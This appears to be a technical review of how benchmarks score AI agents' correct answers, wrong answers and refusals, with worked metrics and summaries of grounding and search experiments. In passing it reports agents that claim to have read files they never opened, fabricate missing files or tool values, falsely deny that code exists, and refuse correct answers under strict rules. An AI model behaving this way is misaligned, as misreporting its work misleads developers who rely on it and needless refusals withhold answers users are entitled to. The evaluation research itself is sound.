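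The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. Apart from those partly correct answers, this is

W/(W + R).

This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus refusals, and it is meant to measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. But answering a question the model would otherwise have refused never lowers the rate, however likely the answer is to be right. A wrong answer raises the rate. A right answer also raises it, because the denominator loses a refusal, unless the model has no wrong answers. For example, an agent with 30 right answers, 2 wrong answers and 68 refusals has a rate of 2/70, or 2.9%. If it answers 20 of the refused questions and gets them all right, its rate rises to 2/50, or 4%.

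An agent that refuses every question has a perfect rate of 0%. Weak models can also do well. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test.

People may also misread the hallucination rate as the chance that a given answer is wrong. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, while GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%. That implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions for Haiku and 49 for GPT-5. Leaving partly correct answers aside, about 42% of Haiku's answers and 44% of GPT-5's were right, so their answers were about equally reliable, but Haiku answered much less often. The rate works better for comparing models of similar accuracy, where a lower rate does mean fewer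 wrong answers.

Even when an index combines the hallucination rate with accuracy, an agent can still lose points by answering correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test 10% of the firm's overall index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate another 5%. An agent with 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 refused would earn 10.5 of those 15 points. If it then answered two of the refused questions correctly, it would earn 10.4. This problem arises only at high accuracy. For an agent that is right on half the questions and has a hallucination rate of 50%, answering raises the expected score when the agent's chance of being right is above about 67%.

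The Omniscience Index itself is more sensible, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that refusing every question would score 0 and rank fourth among the 36 models they tested. No model came close to this, and even the one that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions. The paper suggests that a later version could deduct half a point for an error, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering to 33%. In a launch note, Artificial Analysis (2025) defended penalties for factual questions in particular, because a model should never make up a fact, whereas an attempt at new code can be useful even if it may not work, which implies that c depends on the task.

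### Three agents and the break-even cost

Suppose a developer runs three versions of an agent on the same 100 questions. The bold one gets 60 right and 40 wrong and never refuses. The moderate one gets 55 right and 20 wrong and refuses 25. The cautious one gets 30 right and 2 wrong and refuses 68.

| Score | Bold | Moderate | Cautious | Answering pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **60%** | 55% | 30% | 0 |
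| Points at c = 1 | 20 | **35** | 28 | 50% |
| Points at c = 4 | −100 | −25 | **22** | 80% |
| RA-F1 | 0.60 | **0.63** | 0.45 | half the current score |
| Reliability, as in *BAPO* | 0.60 | **0.69** | 0.50 | accuracy/(1 + refusal rate) |
| Precision | 60% | 73% | **94%** | current precision |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 100% | 44% | **3%** | never |

Each agent wins on at least one score, so a paper that reports a single score could recommend any of them.

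The developer can avoid picking a score by calculating the break-even penalty for each step towards caution, which is the number of correct answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers removed. Moving from the bold agent to the moderate one loses 5 correct answers and removes 20 wrong ones, so the break-even penalty is 0.25. Moving from the moderate agent to the cautious one loses 25 and removes 18, which gives about 1.4. If c is the penalty for a wrong answer, the bold agent is best when c is below 0.25, the moderate one between 0.25 and 1.4, the cautious one between 1.4 and 15, and refusing every question above 15.

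Any study that reports two of the three shares (right, wrong and refused) gives enough data to calculate the break-even value of c, even if it uses another score. For GPT-4 Turbo on *CRAG*, removing the web pages and the database cut correct answers by 10.1 percentage points and wrong answers by 16.6. The break-even value is 10.1/16.6, or about 0.6, so retrieval is worth using at c = 0.5 but not at c = 1.

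The ratio makes sense only if the change both loses correct answers and removes wrong ones. A change that removes wrong answers without losing correct ones improves the score at every c, and a change that loses correct answers without removing wrong ones never does. The ratio is also unstable when the counts are small. In the 80-question comparison from Liu and colleagues, the original model had 8 fewer correct answers and 4 fewer wrong ones than the trained version, so the break-even value of c was 2. If the difference in wrong answers had been 2, the break-even value would have been 4, and if it had been 6, the value would have been 1.3.

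### How many questions have no answer

The break-even cost is based on scoring a refusal as 0. That is reasonable when the documents answer every question, but when a question has no answer in them, refusing is correct and arguably deserves a point. Which of two agents ranks higher can then depend on how many unanswerable questions the test includes.

Suppose all 100 questions in the example have answers, and that on questions without an answer, the bold agent always makes one up and the moderate agent refuses 80% of the time. A test gives one point for a correct answer, one point for refusing an unanswerable question, and no penalty for errors. If every question has an answer, the bold agent leads by 60 to 55. With both agents behaving the same way, the moderate agent leads by 57.5 to 54 if 10% of the questions have no answer, and by 67.5 to 30 if half have none.

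Half the questions in *TrustSQL* are unanswerable, so a system that refuses everything scores 50 out of 100 at every value of c. Lee and colleagues call a system deployable if it scores above zero, and they accept that refusing everything passes this test. On the flight questions at c = 10, the best system scored 51.4, only 1.4 points more than refusing everything. It first screened out questions that looked unanswerable, then wrote a query with GPT-3.5 and had GPT-4o check the result. It produced a correct query for only 9% of the answerable questions. If 10% of the questions had been unanswerable instead of half, it would have scored about 12, and refusing everything would have scored 10.

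Without the final check, the same system answered 79% of the answerable questions correctly, but its wrong answers rose from about 0.3% to 9% of all questions, and its score at c = 10 fell to −2.5. The check improves the score when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 4, but a company whose analysts read every query before using it might reasonably leave the check out.

*CRAG* has the opposite problem. It estimates that the first five web pages contain the needed facts for about 69% of the questions, and all 50 pages for about 85%. The score gives 0 for any refusal, whether or not the supplied pages held the answer, and 1 for a correct answer from memory. An agent instructed to use only the supplied pages, and to refuse when they lack the answer, can therefore follow its instructions perfectly and still not get full marks. The score can measure how much this strict grounding lowers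 an agent's result, but not how well the agent follows it.

Both problems are easier to handle if a study reports results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately. Readers can then see the false refusals and the missed refusals, and can reweight the two sets of results to match the questions employees actually ask. Lee and colleagues publish separate results for the answerable questions, which makes the calculation for a 10% share possible.

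### Recognising a refusal

All of these scores require a person or program to sort replies into right, wrong and refused, but some replies don't fit neatly. The Lisbon agent might write, "The handbook gives no figure for Portugal, though staff on German contracts get 16 weeks." A person would see a refusal with some extra information, but a program that looks for the words "not found" would miss the refusal and might count the reply as a wrong answer. Requiring a fixed phrase for refusals makes this less likely. In Liu and colleagues' work, the model has to put "I DON'T KNOW" in a marked box if it can't solve the question, and GPT-4 judges whether the boxed answers are correct.

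Hedged guesses are harder to score. The grading instructions for Jackson and colleagues' test include a question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The right answer is Carl Ginet. The sample reply says that the model isn't aware of who did, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The instructions count this as a refusal, worth 0. Chandradevan and colleagues' rule, which accepts any reply that contains the reference answer, would count it as correct. Under the first rule, a hedged guess scores 0 whether it is right or wrong, so hedging avoids the penalty for an error but also forfeits the point for a correct answer. This scoring suits a reader who ignores guesses, but it conflicts with OpenAI's ranking, in which a hedged right answer is better than no answer.

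Tests can count a reply as a refusal even though the agent never decided to refuse. In *CRAG*, the 0-point class also covers empty replies caused by system errors and requests to clarify the question. An agent that crashes on hard questions therefore gets the same score as one that recognises they are too hard and refuses. Chandradevan and colleagues avoid this by putting runs that end without an answer in a separate class.

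Many studies now use a language model as the judge. *CRAG* first checks for an exact match with the reference answer. It sends the remaining replies to ChatGPT and Llama 3 and averages their results to offset any bias a model has towards its own style. Measured against human grading, ChatGPT had an F1 score of 94.7% and Llama 3 had 98.9%. That is good agreement, but judges can still differ by a few points. *TruthRL* graded the same outputs with three different models. The fine-tuned model scored 1.4 with a Llama judge and 6.7 with a Gemma judge. The ordinary model beat it by about four points with the Llama judge and lost narrowly with the Gemma judge. *TruthRL*'s own method led by about 20 points or more with all three judges.

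A few misjudged refusals change scores most for agents that make few errors. If a judge marks 3 of the cautious agent's 68 refusals as wrong answers, its hallucination rate rises from 2.9% to 7.1%, its precision falls from 94% to 86%, and its score at c = 4 drops from 22 to 10. The bold agent has no refusals to misjudge, so its scores would not change.

A strict text matcher can instead reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. If it rejects 30% of them, an answer with probability p of being right has only a 0.7p chance of earning the point. At c = 1, this raises the threshold for answering from 50% to about 71%, so an agent trained with such a grader can score better by refusing even when its answer is probably right. When Wei and colleagues trained an agent with a rule-based checker as the grader instead of a language model, it learned to refuse almost every question. It got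 3.6% of the questions wrong and, judging by its truthfulness score of −3.6, essentially none right.

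## Experiments on code: an instruction to answer only from files read

Code is useful for testing strict grounding because many questions about it have short answers that a program can check. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models which files define certain functions and classes in open-source projects. They tested each model with ordinary instructions and with a strict rule to state only what it had read or else refuse. Under the strict rule, the share of correct answers rose by 10.0 percentage points for the largest model but fell by 3.1 for the smallest and 0.6 for the third.

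The experiment covers 16 Python repositories (a repository is the full set of files in a software project), ranging from well-known ones such as pandas and NumPy to some that few programmers will know. Each repository has ten questions, all asking for the exact path of the file that defines a given function or class. According to the main text, Claude Opus 4.7 generated the questions. According to the appendix, people wrote the reference answers, which were checked against a fixed version of each repository.

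The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemma-4-31B. They had two tools, one to list a directory's contents and one to read a file. Each model attempted all 160 questions twice under each prompt, which produced 1,917 usable runs, or about 320 for each combination of model and prompt.

The default prompt already told the agent to explore the directories, read the source code instead of relying on memory, cite what it found and look things up when unsure. It didn't mention refusing. The strict prompt replaced this advice with a rule that the agent could state only facts from files it had opened in the session. Every path, class and function in the answer had to come from an opened file, so a name seen only in a directory listing was not enough. If the agent couldn't find the answer after "reasonable exploration", it had to reply "I don't know – not found in the source I read." The prompt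 called refusal "a valid and preferred answer" when the evidence was missing.

### Checking each answer against the log

Elkoussy and Perez applied their automatic grounding check to every run. Here the program looks up each path, function name and code-style identifier from the answer in a list of the paths of the files the agent opened and the names defined in their code. It skips about 60 common names, such as "import" and "json". If the agent opened no files, the answer fails automatically.

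In one run, the question was where ocpp, a small library for charging stations, defines the class ChargePoint. Qwen3.5-397B, under the default prompt, listed two directories, read the file ocpp/charge_point.py in five chunks and then opened three more files, one for each version of the charging protocol. Its answer named ocpp/charge_point.py as the main definition and also described the version-specific classes. The program extracted 76 items from this answer and found 53 on the list. The other 23 made the answer ungrounded. The answer also counted as incorrect, because the reference path was examples/v16/charge_point.py, in a folder that the agent never explored. That verdict is debatable because, according to the paper, the reference is only one of several definitions of ChargePoint.

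Sorting all runs by both tests gives the following shares, first under the default prompt and then under the strict one. The "incorrect" columns include refusals.

| Model | Correct, grounded | Correct, ungrounded | Incorrect, grounded | Incorrect, ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4% → 4.1% | 7.5% → 3.8% | 48.4% → 50.6% | 40.6% → 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0% → 0.3% | 49.7% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 3.4% | 50.3% → 36.9% |
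| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% → 3.4% | 48.8% → 44.7% | 1.6% → 9.7% | 49.7% → 42.2% |

The two larger models were correct about half the time, and almost none of their answers passed the check. This hardly changed when the prompt required every name to come from an opened file. Qwen3.5-397B broke that rule in 96% of its runs, as measured by the program.

### Why "I don't know" counts as grounded

The check requires every file, function or class named in an answer to be on the list. A refusal names none, so it meets this requirement automatically. Elkoussy and Perez call this vacuous grounding. An agent that opens one irrelevant file and then refuses therefore gets the same grounding verdict as an agent that finds the right file and cites it.

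Counting refusals as grounded distorts the apparent effect of the strict prompt. The grounded share rose by 2.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 3.8 for Qwen3.5-397B and 11.6 for Gemma, but refusals made up 16.0%, 91.7% and 71.4% of the grounded runs under that prompt. Elkoussy and Perez describe most of the gain for the larger models as refusals. Refusals also account for the gain for Qwen3.5-9B, although they interpret its low percentage as a sign that it read more. It refused in about 28 runs under the strict prompt, while its grounded runs increased by only about 9. Without the refusals, its grounded share fell from 52% to 46%, assuming that it never refused under the default prompt.

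The 91.7% for Qwen3.5-397B is the share of its grounded runs that were refusals, 11 of only about 12. The model refused in about 3% of all its runs, although the paper describes it as refusing whenever its evidence seems insufficient.

Elkoussy and Perez also suggest that the check could work during use as a hard stop, blocking any answer that fails it. In this experiment, a hard stop would have blocked all but one of the roughly 191 correct answers that Qwen3.5-397B, the best agent, gave under the strict prompt. For the two larger models together, 13 actual answers passed under that prompt and 12 of them were correct, so a pass was a strong but rare sign of a correct answer. For the small model, about 9% of the answers that passed were correct, compared with 8% of those that failed, so a pass barely helped identify correct answers. The small model often opened and named a file but was wrong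 about its contents, which the check can't catch because the file's name was in the log.

### What the strict rule cost

The paper doesn't report refusal rates, but we can estimate them by multiplying the share of runs that were grounded under the strict prompt by the share of grounded runs that were refusals. This gives 8.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, 3.4% for Qwen3.5-397B and 9.4% for Gemma. Subtracting the refusals from the incorrect runs leaves the wrong answers, which we can use to calculate the break-even ratio, the number of correct answers lost for each wrong one removed.

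| Model | Correct, default → strict | Wrong, default → strict | Refused, strict | Extra file reads per run | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% → 7.8% | 89.1% → 83.4% | 8.8% | 1.05 | about 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49.7% → 59.7% | 50.3% → 36.9% | 3.4% | 7.03 | none needed |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.8% → 48.1% | 51.3% → 42.5% | 9.4% | 0.36 | about 0.07 |

These are estimates and could be wrong in either direction. If the models sometimes refused under the default prompt, that prompt produced fewer wrong answers than the table shows, and the strict rule removed fewer. Such refusals were probably rare, since nothing in the default prompt encouraged them. A refusal from an agent that opened no file counts as ungrounded and is not included in the estimated refusals, so the strict prompt may have left fewer wrong answers than shown.

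Qwen3.5-397B did better on both counts. Its wrong answers fell by 13.4 points, while correct answers rose by 10.0 and refusals by 3.4, so most of the benefit came from finding the answer. Refusals can't make fixed answers more correct, so the model must have worked differently. In the log, it made about seven more file reads per run, though some of these may be further chunks of the same long file. The strict prompt can produce this effect without the refusal clause, because it rules out names seen only in a directory listing, so the agent must open the file.

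Gemma hardly read more than before. It refused about 30 runs, and it gave about 28 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer correct ones. If it had refused 30 runs at random, it would have lost about 15 correct answers. Either it refused mainly on questions it was going to get wrong, or it lost some correct answers and gained others elsewhere. We can't tell which from the shares alone, but either way the result is good for a developer unless a wrong answer does almost no harm.

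The break-even penalty of 0.55 per wrong answer makes Qwen3.5-9B look better than it is. At that penalty, both versions of the agent score about −38 points per 100 questions, while an agent that refused everything would score 0. Refusing everything is the better policy for this model whenever a wrong answer loses more than about an eighth of what a right one earns. Under the strict prompt, the precision of its answers fell from 10.9% to about 8.6%, while precision rose from 50% to 62% for the large Qwen model and from 49% to 53% for Gemma.

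Some of these differences may be noise. If all runs were independent, chance could easily produce a gap of about 4 points between the two prompts for the larger models. The 10-point gain is about two and a half times that, so it is probably real, while Gemma's loss of two runs is indistinguishable from zero. The small model had 10 fewer correct runs and 18 fewer wrong ones under the strict prompt. Its break-even cost would have been about 0.2 if five more of its strict-prompt answers had been right instead of wrong, and about 1.2 if five more had been wrong instead of right. The runs aren't independent, because each model answered every question twice under each prompt and each repository supplied about 20 of those runs. The true uncertainty is therefore larger if some repositories suit one prompt better.

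### Ungrounded answers may not come from memory

Elkoussy and Perez interpret the many correct but ungrounded answers as a sign that models answer from memory when looking things up becomes laborious. Some runs fit that explanation. When asked where matplotlib defines the function print_progress, Qwen3.5-9B listed three directories, opened no files and named the package's main file. The function is in a helper script in a folder that the agent never looked at.

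But an answer can fail the check for other reasons. One unmatched name is enough, and both prompts include an instruction to give a "thorough answer" that cites files, classes, functions and code patterns. A longer answer is more likely to include a name that isn't on the list. The ChargePoint answer failed after eight file reads. The list contains only names that the opened code defines, so an answer can also fail by mentioning a function that the agent saw in use but whose definition is in another file. Some agents probably worked out the location from the directory tree, since charge_point.py is a reasonable guess for ChargePoint even without any knowledge of the project. Elkoussy and Perez report that answering without opening a file was the most common way to fail under the default prompt, but they don't say how many of those answers came from the tree and how many from memory.

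In a second test of grounding, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read each question, tool log and answer and judged whether the log supported every claim. It accepted 6.4% of answers as supported, compared with the program's 20.9%. For the two larger models under the default prompt, the two methods agreed on about 98% of runs, so text matching alone does not explain the failures. However, the judge, like the program, had to reject an answer for a single unsupported detail. Neither method measures whether the file path, the only thing the user asked for, came from a file the agent had read.

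Testing models without the repository measures their memory more directly. In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked four models 528 questions about ten Python projects under three conditions: no repository, the code without its comments and documentation, and the full repository. Access to the code raised the average score by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same control in the location experiment would have shown how many of the paths each model could give from memory.

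Elkoussy and Perez instead look for evidence in project popularity, assuming that models remember famous projects better, but their results are contradictory. In the main text, they report that models under the default prompt got 52.0% right on the most popular projects and 24.0% on the least popular. In the appendix, they give the same figures the other way round and explain that famous libraries are larger and harder to search.

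The group sizes suggest that the main text is right and the appendix table has its labels reversed. Each repository contributed 60 runs per prompt, so the table's groups of 300, 240 and 420 runs correspond to five, four and seven repositories. The paper lists five popular projects, three middling ones and eight obscure ones, so the row labelled "low" has the right size for the popular group. The other two groups also match if the returns library moves from the obscure group to the middling one, which fits its stated popularity rank.

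With the labels corrected in this way, the strict prompt lowered correctness from 52.0% to 50.3% on popular projects and raised it from 24.0% to 29.3% on obscure ones. This is roughly what we would expect if the rule hurts where the agent remembers the code well and helps where it has to read. However, the differences are small for groups of this size, and Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that popular repositories also differ from obscure ones in size and complexity. They suggest private repositories, which no model can have seen in training, as a cleaner test.

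The scoring may also be unfair to the small model. An answer counts as correct if it contains all the reference items, which include the function's name as well as its path, so read literally, the rule would fail an answer that gave only the correct path. In the paper's one example of a correct and grounded run, the question was where the requests library defines the function `request`, and Qwen3.5-9B answered with only the path `src/requests/api.py`, which happens to contain the word "request". If the model often gave only a path, the scoring rule partly explains its 11% correctness and the large share of its runs that were grounded but incorrect. The paper doesn't give enough examples to tell.

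The lack of a search tool in these experiments is a bigger limitation for anyone running a coding agent today. Current coding agents have text search and can find the file that defines a named class with one command. Without it, the agent had to guess which folder to open, and half the answers were wrong even for the better models. An agent with text search would need to refuse less often on questions like these, and its refusals would be stronger evidence that the answer is not in the files.

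### When an agent denies that the code exists

The strict prompt's refusal, "Not found in the source I read", is true whenever the agent has read something and not found the answer. Agents that answer questions about code also make a stronger claim, that the thing they were asked about doesn't exist.

Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, measured how often this happens. They compared two designs on 720 questions about 15 Python repositories, testing each design with four models. In one, an agent searched an index of the code by meaning. In the other, a planning agent sent a second agent to explore the files with text search and return a short result. The index-based agent answered 65.2% of the questions well enough to pass, compared with 46.2% for the delegating agent.

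The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify all 1,621 failed answers by what was wrong with them, and two researchers checked a sample of 400 by hand. Premise denial, a claim that the requested code does not exist, accounted for 94 of the index-based agent's failures (14.9%) and 84 of the delegating agent's (8.5%). As a share of all questions, the rates are nearly equal, at about 3.3% and 2.9%. The shares of failures differ because the delegating agent failed more often in other ways, though the paper treats the gap as a difference between the designs. The true rates of premise denial may be higher, since the classification left out answers that earned partial credit.

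All of these denials were false, because the question set includes only questions whose answers could be traced to the repository. For a developer, a false denial is worse than a refusal. A developer who reads "not found" knows to keep looking, but may write a duplicate function if told that none exists. Grading every "there is no such function" as a refusal would therefore score some of the most misleading answers as harmless.

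Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues didn't test an instruction to refuse, but their classification of causes shows how many failures such an instruction could affect. In 580 failures, the agent searched at length and never reached the right code, yet only 6% of those runs ended with no answer. In another 173, it answered after little or no reading. Together these are 46% of all failures, and in each the agent could accurately have reported "not found in the source I read". In a further 161 failures, the agent read the right file and misreported it, which a rule about reading first would not prevent.

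The largest group of failures for the delegating agent, 414 of 990, arose at the hand-off between the planner and its helper, and in 91% of these the agent still gave a fluent, confident answer. A planner under strict grounding would depend on its helper to report clearly when a search found nothing, because otherwise it would have no reason to refuse.

An agent can sometimes establish that code doesn't exist, because it can search a whole repository. *PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that coding agents find, tells its checking agent that absence "must be proven repo-wide", with a text search across the whole snapshot of the code. Under the same instructions, shifted line numbers and renamed identifiers don't count as absence. Even a complete search shows only that one spelling is absent, so an agent that searches for "ChargePoint" and finds nothing can't rule out a class called "Charger"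 that does the same job.

The log matters here too, because an agent's account of its search can be false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a review of about 100 configuration files in which Claude Fable 5 reported reading all of them in full. It had never opened 22, including the one with the only planted defect, and it did not report that defect. In another review, an agent claimed to have read all 221 modules of a program, "not a sample", but had skipped 46. A developer who wants to rely on "I read everything and it isn't there" should compare the claim with the list of files opened, which a program can do in a fraction of a second.

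### Code benchmarks have almost no unanswerable questions

Every question in the location experiment had an answer in the available repository files, so every refusal counted as false and the strict prompt could never get credit for a correct one. The experiment can show how many correct and wrong answers refusals replace, but not how the agent responds when asked about a function that doesn't exist. The main benchmarks for questions about code also lack unanswerable questions, mostly by design.

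Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues used the 720 questions from *SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Its reviewers discarded any question whose answer they couldn't ground in the code and documentation. In *Code-QA-Bench*, an agent explores the code and produces a verified answer before deriving a question from it, partly to avoid unanswerable questions. In *RepoProbe* (2026), every question has a reference answer that a developer has accepted. These are sensible ways to get reliable reference answers, but they remove the cases in which "not found" would be right.

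*SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also attaches a verified answer to each of its 260 questions, and its prompt asks for a complete answer with evidence and gives no option to refuse. The researchers first had three strong models try the candidate questions without seeing the repository, then dropped the questions that the models answered well. This makes the benchmark a good test of whether an agent can explore code, but it also removes the questions that models can answer from memory, which are the ones where strict grounding loses correct answers. Strict grounding would therefore lose fewer correct answers on this benchmark than it would for a team that asks mostly about well-known libraries.

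Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CoReQA*, come closest to including unanswerable questions, apparently by accident. They turned discussions on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems, into 1,563 question-and-answer pairs. Their prompt let the model that wrote the reference answers reply that it "could not find a solution" if the discussion held none. They don't report how many such replies remain or score them separately. Giving models relevant passages from the repository raised their average accuracy only from 6.37 to 6.40 out of 10. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the simple keyword search that picked the passages, but the reference answers come from developers' comments, and some may not be in the code at all. A strictly grounded agent would lose points for correctly refusing those questions.

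The scoring also encourages models to answer. In *SWE-QA*, a language model awards up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. Kimi K2 scored 51.5 out of 100 without access to the repository, including 7.4 of the 20 points for correctness and 31 of the 40 for relevance and clarity. An answer from memory can get about half the marks while being mostly wrong, and a one-line refusal could hardly score as high. This kind of rubric therefore rewards guessing even more than right-or-wrong grading, which gives no marks for a wrong guess.

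Researchers could fill the gap by deleting a file and then asking about its contents. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) ran a similar test with editing tasks, withholding facts that the agent needed to make a correct change. Most of the agents carried on regardless. Some guessed a value or left a placeholder, some searched elsewhere in the repository, and in one run the agent created all eight missing files with invented contents. Anthropic's Opus model reported the missing file in every trial, while the smaller Haiku fabricated it in three of eight. Eight trials are too few for a reliable rate, and an agent that must produce an edit is under more pressure to invent something than one that may answer "not found". Still, both models received the same task with the same file missing, so whether the agent reported the missing file or fabricated it depended largely on the model.

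## Experiments on document search: what makes an agent refuse

In the code experiment, every question had an answer in the files, so refusing was always wrong. Chandradevan and colleagues ran each of 557 questions twice, once with the passages that answer it and once with those passages deleted, so that there was no answer to find. They compared two ways to make an agent refuse: a rule in the system prompt, and a message from the search tool that it had found nothing reliable. For three of the seven agents, the tool message worked far better than the rule. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory despite the message. The rule did make Opus refuse more often, but most of the extra refusals replaced correct answers.

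### The same question with and without its passages

The agents searched 21 million passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia using BM25, which scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, supplied 257 questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two articles, supplied 300. In the deleted-passage runs, a filter removed the articles that held the answer, about 30 passages per question, along with any other passage that contained the answer as text. The tool still returned its usual number of passages, five for most agents, so agents couldn't detect the deletion from a shorter list. Agents could search up to eight times.

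The researchers checked all 266,969 passages that agents saw in these runs and found no accepted answer in any of them, so a correct answer could only come from memory.

The standard system prompt, used for all agents except Search-R1, which kept its own, already allowed refusals by requiring an agent that couldn't answer to write "unknown" on its last line. The study therefore compares ways of getting agents to use an option they already have. The prompt condition added one sentence saying that an agent without supporting evidence "must answer unknown rather than guess". The tool condition left the prompt unchanged, but the search returned a message instead of passages. The message contained the code NULL_RESULT, the explanation "No reliable results were found for this query", and a note that the index might not contain the information. In the main comparison, an oracle (a program that can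 identify the questions whose passages were deleted) triggered this message on every search in deleted-passage runs and never in other runs.

### Three agents that follow the tool

Permission to refuse had little effect by itself. On the deleted-passage questions, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 24.4% of the time on average and gave a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Across all the agents, 65% of the wrong answers to these questions copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage. The extra sentence in the prompt raised refusals to 32.3%. The tool message raised them to 83.7% and cut wrong answers to 10.5%.

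Refusing could lose these agents few correct answers, because they rarely answered correctly from memory. On average they did so on 6.8% of the questions with the ordinary tool, 4.9% with the extra sentence and 3.9% with the tool message. The break-even penalty is therefore about 0.4 for the sentence and only 0.05 for the message.

After the message, Qwen3-32B refused 99.6% of the Natural Questions and all of the HotpotQA questions, while Haiku refused only 34.2% of the Natural Questions. The message did not make the agents stop searching earlier. Haiku searched as often as before, and Qwen3-8B went from 1.4 to 4.1 searches per question on HotpotQA. Qwen3-32B already stopped after about one search before the message. Mentioning possible refusals in the tool's description changed Qwen3-8B's refusal rates by less than two percentage points.

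### Five wordings of the message

The researchers tried five versions of the message, again with the oracle deciding when to send it. The table shows the share of deleted-passage questions the agent refused, with the ordinary tool and the prompt rule for comparison.

| What the agent receives | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, Natural Questions only | Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
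| Ordinary passages | 24.4% | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary passages and the prompt rule | 32.3% | 24.9% | 17.3% |
| Passages under a low-confidence warning | 29.2% | 17.5% | 1.8% |
| An empty result list | 79.4% | 25.3% | not tested on Opus |
| The code NULL_RESULT | 79.5% | 25.3% | 2.9% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| The code, an explanation and advice | 92.5% | 69.6% | 5.9% |

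The advice was to try a different query, or to answer "unknown" if the search results didn't contain the answer. It had the largest effect on Haiku, whose refusals on Natural Questions doubled, while the two Qwen models did nearly as well without it.

The warning failed because the agents could still see the five passages and tended to take an answer from one of them. An empty list had almost the same effect as the code, so most of the gain for these agents came from withholding the irrelevant text. Adding "results may be unreliable" to a search tool is therefore likely to have little effect.

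### Why the prompt did so little

Other experiments have had much better results with prompts. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models on questions from the same two datasets, with five passages per question and no searching. The models were told to abstain if the passages held too little information, and they answered at most 3% of the questions whose supporting passages were missing. When one passage had been edited to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name.

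In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026), a similar instruction was much less effective. Twelve models were told to reply "unanswerable" to questions that the documents didn't answer, but they answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of them. Many passages in that test named the right people and places but lacked the needed fact, which may be why the models did much worse than Setiawan's.

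The form of the reply may matter too. Setiawan's models had to fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain" in every reply. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found that a similar requirement had a large effect. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance and made the tool return an unusable result. The model invented a value, repeated a bad one, or gave a false reason for declining in 14.1% of cases. Telling the model to check the result lowered this to 6.5%. Making it first write a line marking the retrieval as OK or FAILED lowered it to 0.87%.

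That fix is easy, but every result in this test was unusable, so the test can't show how often the added line would make a model reject a usable result. Spotting a blank or garbled value is also easier than noticing that five fluent passages don't answer the question. Under the same basic prompt, the model never misled the user when the tool reported an error, but it did so 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success and returned a redacted value. This fits the search results, since an ordinary search tool reports success every time.

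### Agents that answer from memory

When the tool message included an explanation, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 refused 3.2% of the deleted-passage questions. They answered 39% correctly with no supporting passage, compared with 37% when the tool returned passages. On Natural Questions, Sonnet roughly doubled its searches before answering, while Opus didn't search more.

The rule in the prompt had more effect on these two. The table shows results for the deleted-passage questions without and with the rule. It leaves out runs that ended with no answer, which made up nearly 30% of Sonnet's runs on Natural Questions.

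| Agent and questions | Refused | Wrong | Correct from memory | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, Natural Questions | 0.4% → 21.4% | 52.9% → 50.6% | 41.6% → 22.2% | about 8 |
| Opus 5.5, HotpotQA | 2.0% → 20.0% | 49.7% → 44.0% | 41.3% → 29.0% | about 2.2 |
| Sonnet 5.5, Natural Questions | 0.8% → 11.3% | 35.0% → 30.0% | 35.0% → 31.1% | about 0.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5, HotpotQA | 2.3% → 16.7% | 47.7% → 40.3% | 28.3% → 25.7% | about 0.35 |

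On Natural Questions, Opus lost about 50 correct answers and avoided about 6 wrong ones, a break-even cost of about 8. Refusing at random would have given about 0.8, so these refusals were much worse than random. Among the answers Opus still gave, the share that was correct fell from 44% to 30%. The exact figure of 8 is uncertain because a change of 6 wrong answers in 257 questions could easily be chance, but the loss of correct answers is far too large to be chance.

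One possible explanation is that the rule requires evidence, and a misleading passage can look like evidence. Opus would then withhold a correct answer it remembered if no passage supported it, but still give a wrong answer taken from a passage. The tool-message results fit this explanation. When Opus had no passages to mislead it, its wrong answers on Natural Questions fell from 52.9% to 46.3%, and its correct ones rose from 41.6% to 46.3%.

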